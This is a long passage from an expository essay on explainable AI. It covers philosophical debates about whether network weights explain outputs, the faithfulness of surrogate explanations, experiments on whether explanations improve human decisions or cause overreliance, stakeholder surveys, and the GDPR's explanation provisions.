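The claim about verification is mistaken. Páez bases it on the fact that such models are often not identifiable. In the textbook definition he quotes, this means that even a very large training set would not be enough to determine a single setting of the parameters. For example, the smallest possible network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. If the data show that the output is always six times the input, the weights could be 2 and 3, or 3 and 2, or 1 and 6. Nobody can tell which from the data alone, but anyone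 who opens the file in which the developer stored the network can read that they are 2 and 3.

The same is true of a network with millions of weights. Non-identifiability is a problem for people who try to infer a model's parameters from its behaviour, such as an auditor when a company shares only outputs. The company's own engineers can still read the weights and check that they produce the output. In 2019 Páez also argued that many opaque models are random, but the randomness he described comes mainly from training. By 2024 he accepted that a trained model "does not behave stochastically".

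Páez's better objection is that Hempel required general laws, whereas weights describe a single artefact. He overstates this when he writes that there is nothing general in a trained model, since he says in the same chapter that models resemble laws of nature because they cover infinitely many possible inputs. But Hempel also ruled out laws that refer to particular things, and one bank's network is a particular thing. The argument from weights to output is therefore valid and has true premises, but it is not an explanation in Hempel's sense.

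Erasmus and colleagues also apply Salmon's theory, according to which we explain an event by tracing the physical processes that led to it. Páez replies that the steps in a network are mathematical, so talk of causes is only an analogy. Woodward's interventionism avoids this difficulty because changing a weight can change an output. Páez thinks an interventionist theory would have suited Erasmus and colleagues better.

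The strongest part of the reply is the claim that nobody can make sense of the weights, but that claim is about understanding rather than truth. An engineer can state exactly how a network produced an output, even if almost nobody will understand the statement. So Erasmus and colleagues are right that complexity does not prevent us from giving a true account of a network, and Páez is right that such an account does not help the people explainable AI is meant to serve.

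None of this shows that methods such as LIME provide scientific explanations, and the philosopher Juan Durán, like Páez, denies that current methods do. Some accounts may also be both true and readable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations which researchers can extract and understand. They also hold that how well an explanation fits a model is well defined. If they are right, researchers have an alternative to reading millions of weights or relying on a simple surrogate.

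### The defence of post-hoc explanations in medicine

Critics of post-hoc explanations in medicine have made much the same objection as Rudin. Babic and colleagues called these explanations "fool's gold" that gives doctors only a substitute for understanding. Another group found that some methods produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models.

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, accept that post-hoc explanations only approximate how a black box reaches its outputs, but argue that doctors can still benefit from them. One benefit is functional understanding. In an experiment by Wang and Yin, explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input. Hatherley and colleagues think a doctor who can do this can better judge how much weight an output deserves.

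They also cite a study by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists used an AI system to look for lung lesions on chest X-rays. The radiologists' accuracy was 4.7 percentage points higher with maps highlighting the regions behind the system's output than with the black box alone. With the maps, they were also more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

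This is evidence of a benefit, but not necessarily of understanding. A highlighted region could help just by showing a radiologist where to look again. Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge that explanations made human-AI teams perform worse in other studies, and they call for research into when explanations help.

Hatherley and colleagues also argue that medicine already relies on explanations that do not match the reasoning behind them. Human experts often cannot say how they reached a judgement, and their explanations may be biased or overconfident. They ask why post-hoc explanations should meet a higher standard. One answer is that patients can question a doctor, who may then reconsider, whereas a surrogate's rule does not change when somebody doubts it. The comparison could also be a reason to check doctors' explanations more carefully.

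Hatherley and colleagues point out that a justification can be good even if it was not the real reason for a decision. They imagine a manager who rejects a proposal to improve the company's technical systems because it might threaten his job, but says that there is no money. Lack of money would be a good reason to reject it. But they concede that such a justification is an unreliable guide to action, since the manager would still say no if someone found the money. Similarly, the loan applicant who raised their income to 40 because of the surrogate's rule would still be refused.

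To justify relying on a system, they suggest combining post-hoc explanations with information about who built it, how reliable it is and where it is known to fail. They present explanations as a partial solution to opacity, to be used alongside other tools.

Others want a stricter standard for medicine. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, warn that plausible but unfaithful explanations can give doctors misplaced confidence. They describe a dispute in which Alex London puts accuracy first, because many treatments work although nobody knows why, while Florian Boge and Axel Mosig want medical explanations to contain causal hypotheses that researchers can test. Mattioli and Pelillo let the standard vary with the task. A feature attribution may be enough to communicate a risk, but a doctor who has to justify an intervention needs a counterfactual or an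 account of the mechanism.

Faithfulness to the model would not be enough for that second purpose, because a faithful account of the pneumonia model would still present asthma as lowering a patient's risk.

### Fitting the record without claiming the truth

Van Fraassen, whose analysis of why-questions influenced the pragmatic turn, also defended a view of science called constructive empiricism. On this view, a good theory must fit everything people can observe, but scientists who accept it need not believe what it says about things they cannot observe, such as electrons. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to surrogates.

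In one approach, developers require a surrogate to reproduce every recorded output of the original model, but do not claim that it shows the model's real reasoning. If a new output contradicts the surrogate, a fixed procedure must revise it until it fits all the records again. The developers keep the records, the surrogate, the procedure and its documentation together for as long as the model is in use, so that engineers, customers and auditors can all take their explanations from the same source. This is stricter than usual practice, which tolerates some errors on recorded cases, but also more modest, because it guarantees nothing about unrecorded cases.

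Müller and colleagues tested the proposal on a small neural network that sorts abalone, a kind of sea snail, into three classes. The network's accuracy of only 64% did not matter for the test, because the surrogate had to reproduce the network's outputs, mistakes included. For each animal, LIME picked out up to three measurements that most influenced the output. The algorithm then built rules in the form of boxes, each giving a range for every chosen measurement and the class the network assigns within those ranges.

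After 4,177 animals, the surrogate had 20 boxes and fitted all the records. Only 187 animals, or 4.5%, had required a revision. The small number of boxes matters because a list of the 4,177 outputs would fit the records just as well without helping anyone understand the network.

The boxes depend on the network more than they appear to. The measurements that matter vary from animal to animal, so the procedure has to run LIME on the network before it can find the right box for a new animal. Someone with only the 20 boxes could not always predict what the network would do.

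A surrogate's fit to past records is also weak support for its advice. Suppose none of the stricter lender's past applicants had an income of at least 40 and a debt above 10. The surrogate that considers only income would then fit every record. An applicant with an income of 35 and a debt of 12 might follow its advice, raise their income to 40 and be refused again. The procedure would correct the surrogate only after this applicant had acted on its advice. Van Fraassen's own standard was higher, since he wanted theories to fit all observable events, including those nobody has observed yet.

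Developers can read a network's weights, so the weights are not like electrons either. The proposal therefore suits developers less well than outsiders who see only outputs. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that several surrogates can fit all the records while following different rules. To narrow the choice, they recommend also recording other data, such as LIME's scores. This helps only as far as those scores are reliable.

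### What an explanation has to disclose

Supporters and critics of surrogates agree that users need to know the surrogates' limits. Mittelstadt and colleagues want users to know where a surrogate is reliable, where it fails and where its behaviour is uncertain. They add that users have to understand these limits, so a note in the technical documentation is not enough for a layperson. In their list of questions for developers, Müller and colleagues similarly ask under what conditions the surrogate does not cover a case.

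Overall agreement is a poor substitute for this information. In the lender example, applicants cannot tell from "90% agreement" that all the errors predict approval for people the lender would reject, or that all these people have debts above 10. A developer could report both facts by breaking down the errors by outcome and by group.

Testing a surrogate on random applications can miss errors that affect only a small group. If the surrogate disagreed with the original model on one application in 1,000, a test of 3,000 random applications would have only about a 5% chance of finding no errors. A developer who finds none can therefore be fairly confident that the overall error rate is below one in 1,000. But if the surrogate were wrong about everyone in a group that makes up one applicant in 10,000, the same test would still find no errors about three times out of four. The developer should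 also say which kinds of applicant the test hardly covered.

What else to disclose depends on the purpose. An applicant who wants advice needs to know whether anyone has checked the surrogate's what-if answers against the lender's model, and not just its predictions for past applicants. An investigator who suspects discrimination needs to know whether the surrogate uses the same features as the model or only gives similar outputs. For saliency maps, Rudin's husky example is a reason to show the maps for other labels too, so that users can see whether the map depends on the label.

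An explanation cannot disclose all of a surrogate's errors and stay simple. If a model only approves or refuses, the surrogate and an exact list of its errors would together reproduce the model, so the list would be as hard to understand as the model itself. A warning can be much simpler because it does not have to describe what the model does in the cases it excludes. The lender could say that its income rule holds only for people with debts of up to 10. An applicant who owes 12 would not learn how to get the loan, but would know not to rely on the rule.

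## Do explanations improve people's decisions?

Disclosing a surrogate's limits helps only if people notice the warning and act on it, which has to be tested by experiment. Experiments on explainable AI measure whether people like an explanation, understand the model better, or make better decisions. An explanation can please people without teaching them anything, or teach them something that does not improve their decisions, yet researchers often take success on one of these measures as evidence of success on the others.

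### Three levels of evaluation

In their 2017 paper, Doshi-Velez and Kim sorted evaluations by how closely they resemble the explanation's real use.

*Application-grounded evaluation* tests an explanation on real users doing a real task. For instance, researchers have doctors diagnose patients with a diagnostic tool and count the errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend also measuring how much explanations written by people help with the same task. This level gives the strongest evidence about that task, but it takes up experts' time.

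*Human-grounded evaluation* tests people on a simplified task, so researchers can recruit many laypeople and study one factor at a time, such as time pressure. They can measure liking by asking people to choose the better of two explanations. They can measure understanding by asking people to predict the model's output for a given input, which is called forward simulation, or to say what would have to change for the output to be different, but none of these tasks measures people's decisions.

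*Functionally-grounded evaluation* involves no people. Researchers score an explanation on a formal property, such as how few rules it contains or how faithful it is to the model. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this most appropriate once experiments with people had shown that the property matters, but they also allowed it when a method was immature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

Without involving any people, the developer of the surrogate that ignores debt could report its 90% agreement with the stricter lender. The developer could also show the surrogate to students and ask them to predict the lender's decisions. But only a study of real applicants would show whether those who received the surrogate's rule did better when they reapplied.

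### How many papers test explanations on people?

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in Scopus, a database of academic literature. Only 253 had a title or abstract containing terms such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". They read these and counted 128, or 0.7% of all the papers, that had tested their method on people.

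The true share is almost certainly higher. The search only matched "human" or "user" when followed immediately by a word like "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview", so it missed "user study", a common name for such a test. For example, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested explanations on 1,626 people in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, but they call this "user studies" in their abstract, so the search would have missed it.

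Suh and colleagues reply that even if their count were ten times too low, only 7% of papers would include a test on people. They also cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading conferences, one in five of which tested explanations on users. The two figures are hard to compare because one covers a whole database and the other a few selective venues, but in both cases only a minority of papers include such tests.

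The tests that Suh and colleagues did find were often weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part. Many relied on students to evaluate tools meant for pilots, doctors or security experts. Some only asked participants whether they thought the output was explainable, or had them compare it with an alternative that contained obvious errors.

### Does a more faithful explanation help people understand?

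With so few tests on people, researchers mostly compare methods by functional scores, and faithfulness is one of the most popular. They assume that people will understand a model better if the explanation reflects it more accurately. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption directly, using "correctness" for what other researchers call faithfulness.

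Earlier studies had left the question open. Some compared correct explanations with plainly wrong ones, in tasks such as identifying birds, where people could also judge by sight. Others compared explanation methods that differed in appearance and complexity as well as faithfulness. One of these, by Colin and colleagues, found no clear link between faithfulness scores and people's ability to predict a model's outputs.

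Baer and colleagues wanted a task in which common sense would not help. Participants saw a jagged line of 200 points that moved up and down at random, and had to predict whether an AI would put it in class A or class B. In one stretch of 30 points, the researchers had added a peak for class A or a valley for class B. The rest of the line had peaks and valleys of similar size, so nobody could easily tell which one mattered from the line alone.

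A heatmap, which resembled a feature attribution, coloured the stretch that the AI had supposedly used to choose a class. It showed people where to look, but they had to discover for themselves that a peak meant class A and a valley meant class B. Baer and colleagues had assigned the classes by this rule, without an actual AI, so they knew exactly what a perfectly faithful heatmap would show. Researchers rarely know this for a trained network.

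The researchers made the heatmap less faithful by moving it sideways. One group saw a heatmap that covered the whole stretch that mattered, and the others saw one that covered 85%, 70% or 55% of it. At 70%, for example, 9 of the 30 highlighted points lay outside that stretch. The 200 participants, all with university degrees, practised on 20 lines and learned the AI's answer after each. They then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more lines without feedback, a task in which guessing would be right half the time.

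| Overlap with the true stretch | Participants | Average share of correct predictions | Participants who could name the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Participants did clearly worse with an overlap of 70% or 55% than with a perfect one. At 85%, the average was 6.6 percentage points lower than at 100%, but the comparison is inconclusive because the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. This uncertainty matters in practice because, as Baer and colleagues point out, real explanation methods could plausibly differ by about this much.

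Participants' accuracy hardly fell when faithfulness dropped from 70% to 55%. This is weak evidence for Baer and colleagues' suggestion that there may be a threshold below which a further loss of faithfulness does no more harm. At 70%, participants were already only 4.4 points above chance, so their accuracy had little room to fall. Baer and colleagues could rule out a further drop of 10 points or more, but such a drop would have put participants below chance.

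Participants also differed widely, which the averages don't show. With perfectly faithful heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the AI's answers correctly, while many of the rest stayed near chance. With an overlap of 70% or 55%, nobody got more than 75% right. Less faithful heatmaps mainly reduced how many people found a way to predict the AI.

Perfectly faithful explanations were not enough for more than half of the participants who received them. One reason may be that some people did not know how to use the heatmap. When Baer and colleagues asked what pattern the AI used, 23 participants across all four groups described only the coloured areas and did not mention the line underneath.

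Some participants also predicted the AI's answers well without correctly naming its rule. Of the 23 good predictors with perfect heatmaps, 12 named the right rule, nine named a wrong one and two named none. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski judge understanding by correct what-if inferences, and by that standard all 23 understood something about the AI. But forward simulation tests only one such inference, and a person might pass by learning to associate certain shapes with certain answers. Some may also have known the rule but struggled to put it into words.

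People's own ratings were a poor substitute for either test. Of the participants with perfect heatmaps, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 40% of those whose heatmaps had 70% overlap and 37% of those whose heatmaps had 55% overlap. Ratings correlated with accuracy only when the heatmaps were perfect, and even then weakly to moderately, so a satisfaction survey would have been least informative about the worst explanations.

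Every group saw a heatmap, so the experiment cannot show whether a poor heatmap is worse than none. The simulated AI was also always right, so a faithful explanation of it was also a correct guide to the task. This would not be true of the pneumonia model. Baer and colleagues propose varying the AI's accuracy and the explanation's faithfulness separately in future experiments.

### Understanding a model and catching its mistakes

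A model as simple as the ones Rudin recommends is its own most faithful explanation, but faithfulness is not all that matters in an explanation. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 participants on how people use such models.

In their first experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues randomly divided 1,250 people into five groups and asked them to estimate the prices of apartments in New York City. Four groups had a linear model to help them. The model used either two or eight features, and its weights were either visible or hidden. The fifth group had no model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the model's predictions were the same for the four groups that had it, so any difference between those groups came from how the experimenters presented the model.

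For each of 12 apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. Those who could see the weights of the two-feature model guessed its predictions most accurately, so by the standard of forward simulation they understood it best.

This did not lead to better decisions. On ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate on average than the people using it, so they would have done better by following it more closely. But people who saw the simple model followed it no more closely than those who saw the eight-feature model as a black box.

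The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was much too high. People who could see the model's weights stayed closer to this prediction than people who could not. The apartment was invented, so it had no true price. But for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who could see the weights made worse estimates than those who could not.

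In a second experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues divided the prices by ten, in case New York's high prices had confused people, and got nearly the same results. In the third, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, then revised their estimates. The researchers could then calculate the *weight of advice*, the share of the distance to the model's prediction that a person moves. Someone who first says $900,000, sees a prediction of $1,100,000 and settles on $1,000,000 has moved half the distance, a weight of 0.5. The weight of advice did not differ meaningfully between the simple visible model and the complex black box. But people who could see the model's weights were better at correcting its mistakes than their counterparts in the first two experiments.

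This suggested that the weights had distracted people from the apartments. To check, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran a fourth experiment in which some participants saw a note pointing out the unusual apartments. For those participants, seeing the weights was essentially no longer a disadvantage. Designers could add similar notes to other systems, because a program can flag an unusual combination of inputs even when the right answer is unknown. But such notes would not help with mistakes about cases that look ordinary.

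Linear models work the same way today as they did in 2018, so these results do not depend on the technology of that time. They may depend more on the participants, who were laypeople recruited online. In the first two experiments, participants received a flat fee of $2.50, with no bonus for accuracy. A judge who works with the same three-rule model for years might learn where it goes wrong.

### Accepting good advice and bad advice

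Bansal and colleagues noticed that in nearly all the earlier studies where explanations had improved people's decisions, the AI would have done better on its own. When people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, for example, they were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with an AI that explained its advice, compared with 87.0% for the AI alone. In such a task, anything that persuades people to agree with the AI more often will tend to raise their accuracy, whether or not they understand it.

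To remove this advantage, Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answered reasoning questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). The AI, a language model of that time, was right about 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Some participants saw its recommendation and how confident it was. Others also saw an explanation, which for reviews consisted of highlighted words or phrases. For reviews, participants had to get more than 90% right to earn the largest bonuses, so they could not do so by always agreeing with the AI.

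On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone and 89% of the time when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence. The 89% was also higher than the AI's accuracy alone. Adding an explanation of the recommended answer made no significant difference (88%). Explanations didn't significantly help on the other two tasks either.

On the beer reviews and LSAT questions, explanations of the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The second effect is overreliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. Suppose an AI is right 84% of the time. If people's accuracy rises by one percentage point when it is right and falls by five points when it is wrong, their overall accuracy gains 0.84 points and loses 0.80, so the two effects almost cancel out. An experiment that reported only overall accuracy would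 have missed both.

For the book reviews, the same kind of explanation helped when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see these mistakes for themselves and so learned to rely on the AI less.

The study also tested an adaptive format, which added an argument for a second answer when the AI's confidence was low. On the LSAT questions, 63% of participants who saw this format found the AI's help useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only its confidence, but their answers were no more accurate than the second group's.

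However, the researchers took the LSAT explanations for correct answers from a textbook and wrote equally convincing ones for wrong answers, so the explanations did not describe the AI's reasoning. This part of the experiment shows how people respond to a persuasive argument for an answer, not how they respond to learning how a model works.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. People can still do better with the AI's help than without it. In the hotel review study, that help raised people's accuracy by 23.5 points but left them 12.4 points below the AI. Comparing the combination with the better of the two also doesn't show what an explanation adds, because that requires comparing the same advice with and without an explanation.

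In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) made this comparison with 457 US clinicians. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each clinician diagnosed two patients without AI and six with AI predictions. Three of the six predictions came from an ordinary model and three came from a model with a systematic bias. About half the clinicians also saw image-based explanations.

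| AI advice | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | (not applicable) |
| Ordinary model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Clinicians scored 11.3 points lower with the biased model than with no AI, and explanations did not reliably narrow the gap. The data are compatible with explanations widening it by up to 2.7 points or narrowing it by up to 7.2. Explanations could therefore have a useful benefit, but even a 7.2-point gain would leave clinicians worse off than with no AI.

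According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the biased model's explanations plainly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A computer scientist might have seen this as a warning about the model, but the clinicians mostly failed to use it, even though the explanations were displayed while they made the diagnosis.

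### When explanations make checking easier

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) suggest why explanations often fail to prevent overreliance. Drawing on behavioural economics, they propose that people decide how to use an AI's advice by weighing the effort and benefits of each option. A person can accept the advice, ignore it and do the task alone, or check it. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking worth the effort.

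Suppose a worker loses £1 for every wrong answer and the AI is wrong 16% of the time. Accepting its advice without checking costs the worker 16p per answer on average. If checking always catches a mistake but takes effort that the worker values at 20p, checking isn't worthwhile. An explanation that halves the effort to 10p makes checking worthwhile, but one that takes as long to check as doing the original task does not. Raising the penalty to £2 would also make checking worthwhile, even without an explanation.

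This cost-benefit account fits the earlier results quite well. Bansal and colleagues' participants needed only about 17 seconds per review, and they still had to read the rest of the review to check whether the highlighted words were misleading. A doctor who sees which part of an X-ray influenced a model still has to interpret the X-ray. But neither experiment measured the effort of checking, and without that measurement, researchers can make such an account fit almost any result afterwards.

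The evidence is more favourable for visual inspection. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) ran two preregistered experiments, one in manufacturing and one in medicine, that tested experts on inspection tasks from their own work. In manufacturing, the median error rate was five times lower when the AI explained its advice with heatmaps than when it gave no explanation. Radiologists in the medical experiment also detected lung lesions more accurately with heatmaps.

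In both tasks, a heatmap shows an expert where to look for a defect or lesion. If nothing is there, the expert has a reason to overrule the AI. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study had to choose between causes that an X-ray alone may not distinguish, so a highlighted region gave them less to check. This may be why heatmaps helped in one study and not the other, though the AI also made different kinds of mistakes in the two studies.

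A study's result can depend on whether it includes cases where the AI is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but it tested only cases where the AI's advice was correct. Explanations that only made people more willing to agree with the AI would have produced the same benefit.

### Better explanations or better advice?

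Recent trials in medicine have not settled how much explanations add. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, found a low risk of bias in only eight of the studies it assessed. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with an AI's prediction, then with a saliency map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction, and to 88.5% with the map. The second increase was not statistically significant, and since the map came last, practice could account for some of it.

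In another of the eight, 118 people tried either counterfactual explanations or one of two kinds of feature attribution. Those given counterfactuals reported more satisfaction and trust and did better on measures of understanding. However, the participants were not medical experts, and these results don't show that doctors would diagnose patients more accurately.

Language models can explain their advice in sentences, which may suit doctors better than coloured regions. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested such explanations with 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 real cases. One group worked alone. The others had advice from GPT-4 (first released in 2023) in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications,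 or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than those who worked alone and 7.2 points higher than those who saw a single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors.

But asking GPT-4 for a different format also changed its diagnoses. It was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a single diagnosis, a difference of one case out of 20 that could by itself add up to five points to the radiologists' accuracy. Spitzer and colleagues therefore also compared the formats using only the cases in which the advice was equally right or equally wrong in all of them. In those cases, radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list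 and 89.6% with a single diagnosis, and the researchers found no significant effect of the reasoning.

They object that this comparison leaves out the cases in which the model's help mattered most. The step-by-step format still had an advantage in a separate analysis of all the cases, which adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. The two analyses leave uncertain how much of the advantage came from the explanation.

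The radiologists' responses to wrong advice provide little evidence that the step-by-step reasoning helped them catch errors. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, they followed the advice 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% of the time with a single diagnosis. With the list, they adopted a wrong first suggestion 80.0% of the time. The list and the reasoning were of similar length, so the amount of text does not explain the difference. These percentages are based on few cases, since the step-by-step format was wrong in only four of the 20. The formats also did not all fail on the same patients, a problem that a trial could avoid by pairing the same diagnosis with different explanations.

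## What do organisations and the law ask of explanations?

In a company or hospital, the people who build or run an AI system usually decide who sees an explanation, unless the law gives somebody else a right to one. Field studies suggest that explanations have mostly served engineers, and that other users often care more about evidence that a system works than about explanations. European law gives some people affected by automated decisions a right to an explanation, mainly so that they can challenge the decision.

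### Who gets explanations, and what do people want?

In 2020, Umang Bhatt and colleagues reported on interviews with people at about 30 organisations. Most of the explanation methods these organisations used served machine-learning engineers looking for faults in their own models, rather than the people the models affected.

Engineers can misread these methods too. Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues (2020) studied how data scientists used popular tools such as SHAP. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tools' charts often gave people a false sense of security, which led them to overtrust and misuse the tools. If specialists have this trouble, the same charts are unlikely to help patients or loan applicants.

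When Mark Sendak and colleagues built and introduced a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, they asked what doctors and nurses needed. Nyrup and Robinson report that the clinicians wanted to know what data the model used, how its developers had validated it, and which decisions it was meant to support, but did not want the tool to interpret the cause of a patient's sepsis, because treatment would be the same whatever the cause. Sendak and colleagues found that they could also build trust by involving clinicians in development and recognising the work of translating the model's outputs into care.

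This fits Nyrup and Robinson's view that the purpose determines what people need to know. For a disease whose treatment depended on its cause, the same clinicians might have wanted the cause explained. Sendak and colleagues were describing their own tool at the hospital where they introduced it, so their experience shows what one group of clinicians asked for but doesn't establish what clinicians in general need.

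Smith and colleagues asked similar questions about generative AI. Between October 2025 and April 2026 they surveyed 250 people who use generative AI systems, 94 who build them or build products with them, and 56 who work on AI policy. Participants rated how important 13 kinds of information were, from plain-language explanations to independent audits, and reported whether a tool they used provided each one.

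| Group | Average importance (out of 100) | Average availability (share answering "yes") | Share who thought current practice met their needs very well |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-users | 82 | 47% | 28% |
| Policymakers | 83 | 60% | 49% |
| Builders | 84 | 65% | 53% |

Smith and colleagues subtract availability from importance and treat the difference as an unmet need. The size of the difference is hard to interpret because importance is a rating and availability is a share of people. Comparing the groups is more informative. All three rated importance almost equally, and end-users have the largest gap because they reported the lowest availability.

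Smith and colleagues see this as a sign that builders have more influence over which information companies provide. They also partly accept another explanation, that builders know better where to look. Only 29% of end-users, compared with 73% of builders, had heard of or used system cards, documents in which developers describe a system's tests and limits. Many participants did not know what was available. For example, 121 of the 400 did not know whether independent audits existed, and the availability figures exclude such answers.

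Builders were also more likely than end-users to want to understand how a system works, while end-users were more likely to care whether its output was accurate. When Smith and colleagues described a low-stakes task, 72% of end-users put sources among the three most useful kinds of information. When the task was a health question, 44% of end-users chose information about what the system should and should not be used for, up from 12% for the low-stakes task. The sepsis clinicians had asked for similar information.

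These answers are about imagined situations, and people who ask for sources may not check them. But the answers suggest that users want other things besides an account of how a system works, and that many consider something else more important.

### Can testing replace explanation?

If users mainly want to know whether a system works, it may be better to test it than to explain it. Alex London has argued this for medicine, and *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (Buijsman, 2023) recounts his examples. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. They have also harmed patients by trusting plausible theories about why a treatment should work. London concludes that hospitals should choose algorithms, like drugs, by how well they perform in tests.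 He also opposes a general requirement for explanations because it could lead hospitals to use less accurate models, and more patients would die as a result.

Buijsman replies that a doctor who cannot explain how lithium works can still explain that she prescribed it because it has helped patients with similar symptoms, ideally in clinical trials. In his view, an algorithm that helps make a diagnosis is more like an MRI machine, whose workings people can explain in detail, than like a drug. He adds that people often do receive explanations for decisions.

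This reply works better for some uses of AI than for others. A doctor can justify relying on a well-tested model as she would justify prescribing lithium, by saying that it has worked for similar patients, and the model does not have to supply any reasons. But if the model makes the diagnosis in her place, she cannot tell the patient which symptoms led to it. Buijsman accepts that the matter is not settled, since people may trust doctors more for their track record than for their reasons.

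Maya Krishnan goes through the purposes people give for wanting explanations and argues that other methods can serve most of them. To find discrimination, for example, an investigator can compare a model's outcomes between groups and look for bias in the training data. Buijsman largely agrees with her about discrimination, though he thinks explanations may still help find problems that such tests miss. For other purposes, he argues that testing leaves something out.

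| Purpose | What testing can show | What it may leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to adopt a system | How often it is right about people like those it will be used on | Whether it will stay accurate when conditions change |
| Relying on a single output | Whether the case is unlike the training data | Whether the system handled this unusual case sensibly |
| Finding discrimination | Whether outcomes differ between groups | Problems that the chosen measures do not cover |
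| Weighing an output against a person's judgement | How reliable each is and which features the system uses | Who is right when they disagree about a case |
| Contesting a decision | How often such decisions are right | What was wrong with this one |

Disagreements between a doctor and a system show both the value and the limits of testing. Suppose the system answers a yes-or-no question correctly for 90% of patients, the doctor does so for 80%, and their errors are independent. Only the system is right for 18% of patients, and only the doctor is right for 8%. The system is therefore right in 18 out of 26 disagreements, or 69%. A doctor with no other information should always follow the system, and will then be right for 90% of patients.

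If an explanation helped her recognise half of the cases in which only she was right, and never led her to overrule the system wrongly, she would be right for about 94% of patients. If it also led her to overrule the system wrongly for another 4% of patients, she would be back to 90%. Buijsman thinks it is partly an empirical question whether knowing the reasons for an output helps people spot mistakes. The controlled trials have given mixed results, so his reply shows how explanations could help people do this but doesn't establish that they usually do.

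Krishnan herself accepts that explanations may be needed for scientific discovery and for winning the public's trust. Buijsman adds other purposes, including contesting decisions. The case for explanation is much stronger when someone wants to contest a decision. A refused loan applicant who learns that the lender's model is right 95% of the time still cannot tell whether it was wrong about them, or what to object to.

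Another sceptic, Scott Robbins, has a more general objection to requiring explanations. He argues that an explanation is useful only to someone who knows which reasons are acceptable, and that anyone who knows this could write the rules down and would not need machine learning. Buijsman answers that people can often judge a decision even if they couldn't write a rule for making it, just as they can recognise a good driver without being able to describe fully how to drive. A judge, for example, can reject race as a reason for refusing a loan without knowing how to run a bank.

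Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma object that people who use an explanation tool have to trust the tool instead of the model, and would then need another tool to check that one. Buijsman replies that this problem affects some methods more than others. A surrogate may match the model poorly, but a counterfactual correctly identifies a change that would alter the output. Anyone with access to the model can check this by running it on the changed input.

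### What European law means by an intelligible explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions that a computer makes without real human involvement and that significantly affect someone. Under Article 15(1)(h), the person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22(3) generally lets them ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. A recital, one of the introductory paragraphs that help judges interpret the law, mentions a right to an explanation of the decision. Neither article uses that phrase, and for years lawyers disagreed about whether the articles created such a right.

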